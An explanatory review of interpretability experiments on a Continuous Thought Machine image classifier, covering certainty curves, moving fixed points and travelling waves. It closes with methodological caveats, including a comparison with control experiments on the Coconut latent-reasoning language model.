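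Certainty does rise, as Darlow and colleagues reported, but their description of a network that becomes more certain "as it reasons" needs qualifying. Hannagan's tests do not settle whether the curve can help identify mistakes, because he did not compare right and wrong predictions. He also did not test the calibration plots. A stopping rule based on certainty may still save computation, but the number of elapsed ticks will partly determine when it stops.

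### Following a moving target

Hannagan also examined how the state changes. He chose a tick and held everything except the state constant, including the image features, the memory and the units' past inputs, so that the same rule always turned one state into the next. He applied this rule repeatedly until the state reached a fixed point, where it stopped changing.

For a single unit, the rule might be

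new activation = 0.15 × old activation + 0.85 × 10

Starting from 0, this gives 8.5, 9.8 and 9.97, and settles at 10. Each step leaves 15% of the remaining distance. The corresponding factor in the ImageNet network is the spectral radius, which describes how small deviations shrink in the long run. Its median was also 0.15. The procedure settled in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. Further runs from random states, and from the states of other images, always ended at the same fixed point.

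During normal operation the memory changes at every tick, and the fixed point moves with it. Suppose the 10 in the rule rises by 10 each time:

| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| State | 0 | 8.5 | 18.3 | 28.2 | 38.2 |

At tick 5, the state is 1.8 from the previous fixed point and 11.8 from the current one, nearly seven times as far. Hannagan measured average distances of 5.9 and 41.4 in the real network, a ratio of seven. The CTM's state therefore lags one tick behind the fixed point, which moves at each tick.

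This is a useful description of the dynamics but not a sign of learned reasoning, because untrained CTMs also have such fixed points, with an even smaller factor of 0.05. The fixed point's path matters more for the traces, and it is mostly the same for every photograph. The average path accounts for 77% of the fixed point's squared movement per tick. Freezing the query leaves 97% of the movement in place, so most of it does not come from looking around the image.

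Hannagan used the 50-class sample to divide the variation in the fixed points into three parts. The path common to all images accounts for 66%, each class's average deviation from that path for about 10%, and differences between individual images for 24%. These class deviations are almost entirely at right angles to the two main directions of the common path, so a plot of the state's movement in those two directions would look nearly the same for a cat and a fire engine.

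The common path could still have a function, because the CTM multiplies activations. Suppose the common path gives two units activations of 10 and 5 at some tick, and a photograph of a cat raises the first to 11. Their product rises from 50 to 55. If the common path has brought the second unit to −5 at a later tick, the same deviation lowers the product from −50 to −55. The common path would then determine how the memory records each class, and a single frozen state would provide only one way of recording it. Hannagan did not test this possibility.

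### The travelling waves

Darlow and colleagues arranged the CTM's units on a plane, placing units with similar responses near each other, and saw slow waves of activity pass across the plane. They had not trained the network to produce waves and did not attribute any function to them.

Hannagan considered a plausible explanation based on how the network amplifies small disturbances. For example, suppose unit B passes three times its activation to unit A at each tick, A passes nothing back, and each keeps 15% of its own. A disturbance of 1 in B becomes 3 in A at the next tick, then 0.9, then 0.2. Every disturbance dies out eventually, but some grow first. This temporary growth is strong in the ImageNet network. At a typical fixed point, a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grows 3.2-fold in one tick, and training strengthened the effect.

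Neuroscientists call a similar mechanism balanced amplification. In *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, Bondanelli and Ostojic trace it to work by Murphy and Miller on excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the cortex. A long chain of such connections would pass a peak of activity from one group of units to the next, which would look exactly like a travelling wave.

If that were the cause, units further along the chain should peak later. Hannagan estimated each unit's position in the chain and compared it with the tick at which the unit's activation peaked. The rank correlation was −0.08, so the explanation fails. The test used only 16 images and the chain at one tick in the middle of each run, but a wave that depended on the chain should have produced a much clearer relationship. The explanation fails partly because the effective connections change at every tick,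 so no single chain lasts long enough to carry a wave.

His alternative is that the wave is the moving fixed point. The units' fixed-point values peak at different ticks, and their activations follow one tick later. When he sorted the units by the timing of their fixed-point values, the activations and the fixed points formed the same travelling pattern. He acknowledges that this match follows largely from the one-tick delay. The account therefore connects two descriptions of the same movement but does not explain why the units peak in that order.

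Sorted pictures need a control, because sorting units by the time of their peak can make even random activity look like a sequence. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* repeated its analysis of recordings from rats after shifting each neuron's activity by a random amount of time. These pictures differed substantially from the real ones, which showed that sorting alone had not created the sequences. Hannagan reports no such comparison for the CTM. An artefact is less likely here, because so much of the movement is common to all photographs, but an easy check would be to sort the units by their peak times on one set of images and plot their activity on another.

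It is also unknown whether the waves help the network classify anything. Hannagan found no reliable link between the timing of the waves and the attention schedule. Freezing the state stops the waves and ruins the answers, but it also fills the memory with copies of one state, so the test cannot isolate the waves' contribution.

A more selective intervention is possible in principle. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied recurrent networks that solve puzzles and whose states oscillate on the way to a solution. Near the solution, they removed only the oscillating part of the state, once, and let the network continue. One such network then settled sooner and gave the same output, so the oscillation at that stage had only delayed it. Suppressing the oscillation earlier in the run, before the answer was stable, made performance worse. A picture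 of the oscillation could not have shown that it was useful early in the run but unnecessary near the solution.

### How far the results reach

All the main findings come from one trained network, and another CTM might rely on the shared schedule and the individual image to different degrees. The samples are also small. The attention tests used one photograph per class, and many of the other tests used between 16 and 512 photographs. These samples are enough to establish the fall from 72% to 48%, but not to show whether some classes depend on their own queries more than others.

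The tests on the ImageNet model do not carry over to mazes. A query schedule shared by all mazes would have to lead along a different route each time. It is not known whether the CTM has such a schedule or adapts its queries to each maze. Swapping the queries between two mazes would test this directly.

Research on language models has led to a similar caution. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in internal activations instead of written steps in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. In one of these models, Coconut, the probability of the correct next points in a graph rises from step to step, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the model searches several routes at once. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues trained a control model the same way but replaced the activations that Coconut feeds back into itself with learned placeholders. The control showed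 the same pattern, so the feedback was not needed to produce it.

Removing the internal steps hardly affected Coconut on the graph task (98.0% to 97.8%), but a version trained for arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. The models were small, and separate training for each task may explain part of the difference. Aswal and colleagues conclude that claims about such steps need both matched controls and interventions. Hannagan's study has several interventions, but it uses an untrained network as a control only for the dynamics. There is no matched control for the attention schedule, such as a CTM that follows one fixed list of queries from the start of training.
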